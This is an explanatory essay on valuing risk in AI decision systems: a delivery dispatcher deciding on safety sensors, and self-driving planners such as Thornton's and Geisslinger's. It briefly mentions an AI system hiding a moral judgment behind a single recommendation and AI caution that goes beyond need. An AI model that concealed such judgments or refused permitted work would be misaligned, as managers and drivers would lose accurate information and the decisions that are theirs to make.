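Weighting the official rate and the rate inferred from behaviour by their reliability only makes sense if both estimate the same quantity. These weights don't apply to the part of an official rate that reflects a judgment about equal treatment. For example, a company can know exactly what its drivers want and still be unsure whether it owes them more.

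Some philosophers recommend treating moral doubt somewhat like factual doubt. They give each moral view a probability, score how good each action would be if that view were correct, multiply the two and add up the results. The total is the action's expected choiceworthiness:

EC(action) = p₁ × score₁ + p₂ × score₂ + …

Suppose one view holds that the company should protect every driver at the official rate, so buying the sensor is worth $234 − $60, or $174. Another holds that only the drivers' own valuation matters, so buying it is worth $20 − $60, or −$40. If p is the probability that the first view is correct, buying is better when:

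174p − 40 × (1 − p) > 0

This again requires p to be above 19 percent. But both scores are now in dollars, and someone who believes in respecting drivers' choices may object that a $40 loss does not capture the wrong of overriding a competent adult. If they score that wrong at −$500, the first view needs a probability of 74 percent. There is no standard outside the two theories for choosing between −$40 and −$500, which philosophers call the problem of intertheoretic comparison.

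One response is to rescale the views so that each has the same amount at stake in the decision. With two options and two views, the view with a probability above 50 percent then always determines the choice. This seems fair to both sides, but it ignores that the choice may be trivial under one view and grave under the other. Without rescaling, a view that places enormous importance on every preventable death could determine the choice even at a probability of 1 percent.

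Expected choiceworthiness is therefore more useful for testing a decision than for making one. A manager who assigns the equal-protection view an 80 percent probability should buy the sensor under all three scales. At 30 percent, the answer depends on the scale, and an AI system that reported a single recommendation would be hiding the moral judgment involved in choosing one.

### Limits that a calculation may not cross

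All the procedures so far add up gains and losses, and the total can be good even when one person fares badly. Suppose ten icy routes each add a 1-in-50,000 yearly risk of death, and one driver is willing to take them all for a small bonus, for a total added risk of about 1 in 5,000. The expected number of deaths is the same as if ten drivers shared the routes, so a calculation with a single VSL would not favor spreading the risk.

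A cap on the risk the company may impose on any one person would force the dispatcher to divide the routes among the drivers. A minimum protection would guarantee every driver working brakes and legal rest breaks, even if a driver were willing to trade them away. Caps and minimums suit cases where consent is doubtful, because they protect people without anyone having to work out what those people really wanted.

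Somebody still has to choose the cap. A cap of zero would keep every van in the depot, and one set too high would have no effect. The dispatcher would also still need a rate to decide whether to reduce a risk that is already below the cap.

### How engineers have built such choices into cars

Designers of automated cars have had to put these ideas into working code. *The folly of trolleys* (Roff, 2018) argues that many design choices, which become visible once one understands the mathematics, matter far more morally than the trolley problem, the focus of most public debate. For example, every car that slows near a crosswalk trades some of its passenger's time for a pedestrian's safety.

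An engineer could set that trade with official rates by multiplying the size of each possible harm by its probability, as in ordinary risk management. In 2015 the US transport department valued a prevented death at $9.4 million and an hour of local travel at $13.30. A 10-second delay costs one passenger about 3.7 cents, so the car should accept that delay if slowing down cuts the risk of killing someone by more than about 1 in 250 million. If a prevented death were valued at $1 million, the car would slow only if that cut the risk by more than 1 in 27 million.

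This approach lets investigators inspect the calculation after a crash and lets regulators change the numbers. It also lets engineers estimate the probabilities while public officials set the values. Copying drivers' behavior would be a worse way to set the rate, because the pedestrian bears the risk and the driver saves the time. Drivers may also yield more readily to some kinds of pedestrian than to others, and a car that learned from them would pick up the same prejudice.

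Researchers at Stanford University used a different approach. *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (Thornton, 2018) treats rules as constraints that the software must obey and consequences as costs that it tries to minimize. One project was a speed controller for a crosswalk partly hidden by a parked vehicle. *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (Thornton, 2018) describes an early version, which estimates the probability that somebody is crossing and updates it as the sensors reveal more of the road.

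The controller chooses its speed to maximize a score. It gets 100 points for reaching the end of the road, loses 50 for failing to yield to a pedestrian, and loses 5 for going faster than 6 meters per second when it cannot see whether anyone is crossing. The points were chosen by hand to produce the intended behavior and are not based on an official VSL or data on what people would pay.

In a simulation with a hidden pedestrian, a simpler program slowed in proportion to the unseen area, but sped up again too early and narrowly missed the person. Thornton's controller slowed to about 2 meters per second and got stuck behind the parked vehicle, which Thornton calls too conservative. The points were only partly the cause, because the steering software also planned less far ahead at low speeds and could no longer find a way around. Thornton, Lewis and colleagues later tested a controller of this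 kind in a real vehicle on a closed course (*Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, 2018). The test was the first round of a process meant to connect human values to engineering specifications.

Adjusting the points until the car behaves sensibly is a reasonable way to build a prototype. But an outsider learns little from "−50" about how the car trades time against lives, whereas they can compare $9.4 million and $13.30 with the rates used for road design.

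### A planner that shares out risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, reject money values of life as a basis for self-driving cars' decisions. They argue that weighing property damage against injury in money terms would violate human dignity under the German ethics code for automated driving. They also avoid QALYs, because these would favor the young and healthy and the code forbids decisions based on age. They don't rely entirely on fixed rules either, citing the engineer Noah Goodall's warning that a car may do something dangerous to follow a strict rule.

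Their planner instead gives each road user a risk, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm on a scale from 0 to 1. It then scores each possible path with three terms:

cost = w₁ × total risk + w₂ × inequality of risk + w₃ × worst possible harm

Inequality is the sum of the differences in risk between every pair of road users. The full formula also gives less weight to dangers further in the future, because the car has more time to avoid them.

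Each term gives absurd results on its own. Minimizing total risk can put nearly all of it on one person. Minimizing inequality would make the car kill two people for certain rather than take a 1 percent chance of slightly hurting one of them, because two deaths are equal harms. Minimizing the worst harm ignores probability, so the car would injure a whole crowd almost fatally, with certainty, rather than take a 1 percent chance of killing one person.

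Suppose a car has to pass between a cyclist and a truck, and the planner finds these risks, in millionths:

| Position | Risk to passenger | Risk to cyclist | Total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to the cyclist | 2 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Closer to the truck | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |

If only total risk counts, the car moves toward the cyclist. If inequality counts as much as total risk, the scores are 12 and 10, and the car moves toward the truck. The decision flips when inequality has a third of the weight of total risk. People who disagree about fairness can use a break-even test here too, even though no money is involved.

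Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) turned this into open-source software in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. They use US crash data to estimate harm from mass, speed, angle and point of impact. If a 1,500-kilogram car traveling at 10 meters per second hits a stationary 75-kilogram pedestrian, their formula puts the pedestrian's change in speed at 9.5 meters per second and the car's at 0.5. The software does not account for property damage, age, sex or quality of life.

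It also has a maximum acceptable risk. A path that exceeds the limit, such as overtaking a cyclist on a narrow road, is ruled out if a safer one exists. If every path exceeds it, the car chooses based on risk alone, ignoring comfort and travel time. This works better in an emergency than an absolute ban would, because the car always has a permitted option.

Another addition is a responsibility term, which gives somebody who breaks a traffic rule less weight in the total, but never zero. This introduces a rough form of consent, but Geisslinger and colleagues admit its limits, since a car cannot tell a careless pedestrian from one who is running for their life.

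A test in 2,000 simulated scenarios compared a selfish planner for a self-driving car with an ethical one that gave equal weight to all the principles tested. The highest risks to pedestrians and cyclists were significantly lower with the ethical planner, while the highest risks to the car's passengers were similar. In the few simulated crashes, the harm to pedestrians and cyclists was about the same under both planners, so the evidence that the ethical planner would prevent injuries is weak. The test left out the principle of responsibility because the simulated road users never reacted to the car.

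The planner does not put a price on lives, but it still trades risk against time and comfort. Below the risk limit, it adds weighted penalties for risk, lost time and discomfort, and the weights determine how many seconds a given cut in risk is worth. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the final weights and the limit to a social consensus that does not yet exist. A regulator could check them against an official VSL by working out the implied trade between minutes and deaths.

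*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) reports a criticism that some of the planner's principles can directly oppose each other. They do in the cyclist example, and the weights are meant to settle the conflict. The paper's own objection is that the planner considers risk only from the car's point of view, although a driver who has the car in a blind spot faces a different risk. In 683 simulated scenarios, the paper compared a planner that minimized only its own risk with one that also counted risk as others would estimate it. The second planner's own risk was 7.5 to 8.7 percent higher, but the risk to each of the other road users was 8.4 to 22.3 percent lower. A planner that counted only other people's risk did worst overall.

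### Whether passengers should choose the settings

These designs again raise the choice between official and personal values, because a car's owner could be allowed to set the weights. Geisslinger and colleagues describe a proposal for an "ethical knob" that runs from altruist to egoist, with higher insurance premiums for selfish settings. Other researchers use game theory to argue that everyone would be better off with one compulsory setting.

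People's moral views can conflict with what they want for themselves. In a survey that Geisslinger and colleagues cite, most people said that cars minimizing total harm were the most moral, but they tended to prefer riding in one that would protect them at all costs. Krügel found less selfishness in an experiment that replaced certain death with degrees of risk. Participants were willing to take risks themselves to benefit other road users.

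Deciding by who bears the risk works better than always using official values or always using observed choices. A passenger should be free to accept more danger to spare a cyclist, but not to shift danger onto the cyclist, even by paying a higher premium, because the cyclist has not agreed to it. Likewise, the delivery company may offer more protection than the official rate requires, but it should not be able to pay to offer less when a pedestrian would bear the added risk.

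### Developers' rules for general assistants

Chatbots and agents built on general models follow broader guidance, such as *Claude's Constitution*, in which Askell and Carlsmith set out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic wants Claude to treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them, and it considers excessive caution a real drawback. This supports explaining the sensor to a driver and accepting the driver's decision if they refuse it.

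The document also distinguishes the people whose instructions Claude should follow from a group that includes third parties, whose interests it should take into account. A pedestrian gives the dispatcher no instructions, but the pedestrian's interests still count. When values conflict, avoiding harm generally takes priority over being helpful, though Claude is supposed to weigh both rather than consider helpfulness only to break ties.

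None of these principles puts a dollar value on preventing a death. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, but they say rules work better when errors are serious enough that people need to predict and check what a model does, when its judgment may not be robust, or when a lack of firm commitments would encourage people to manipulate it. At least the first two conditions apply to buying safety equipment for thousands of drivers, given how much models' exchange rates change with the task and the wording. A company that builds a dispatcher on such a model therefore has good reason to give it a written rate and let it use its own judgment only when the rate does not fit.

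### Deciding about the sensor

For the original fleet, the dispatcher should start with the crash reports. If at least 19 percent of the people the sensor would save are outside the vans, the dispatcher should recommend buying sensors for everyone, and nobody needs to settle how much the drivers value their own safety.

If the sensor protects almost nobody but the drivers, the company should explain the risk and offer each driver the sensor or the $60. Those who still prefer the money can have it, as long as their total risk stays under the company's cap and refusing the sensor doesn't affect their job. If the company won't pay the $60, it should use the official rate and buy the sensors.

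A person should make this choice for the fleet, because the stakes justify the time. For 50,000 drivers, wrongly refusing the sensor would lose $8.7 million a year at the official rate, and wrongly buying it would lose $2 million a year at the drivers' rate. A manager can hear from the drivers and decide once. A manager who had to review every $60 purchase would start approving them without reading them.

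The dispatcher's report should give the manager the facts about the sensor and the answer at each rate before any recommendation, because a manager who sees the recommendation first may not read the rest. The company should then show the drivers the rate it used and the manager's reasons, so they can object before the vans go out.
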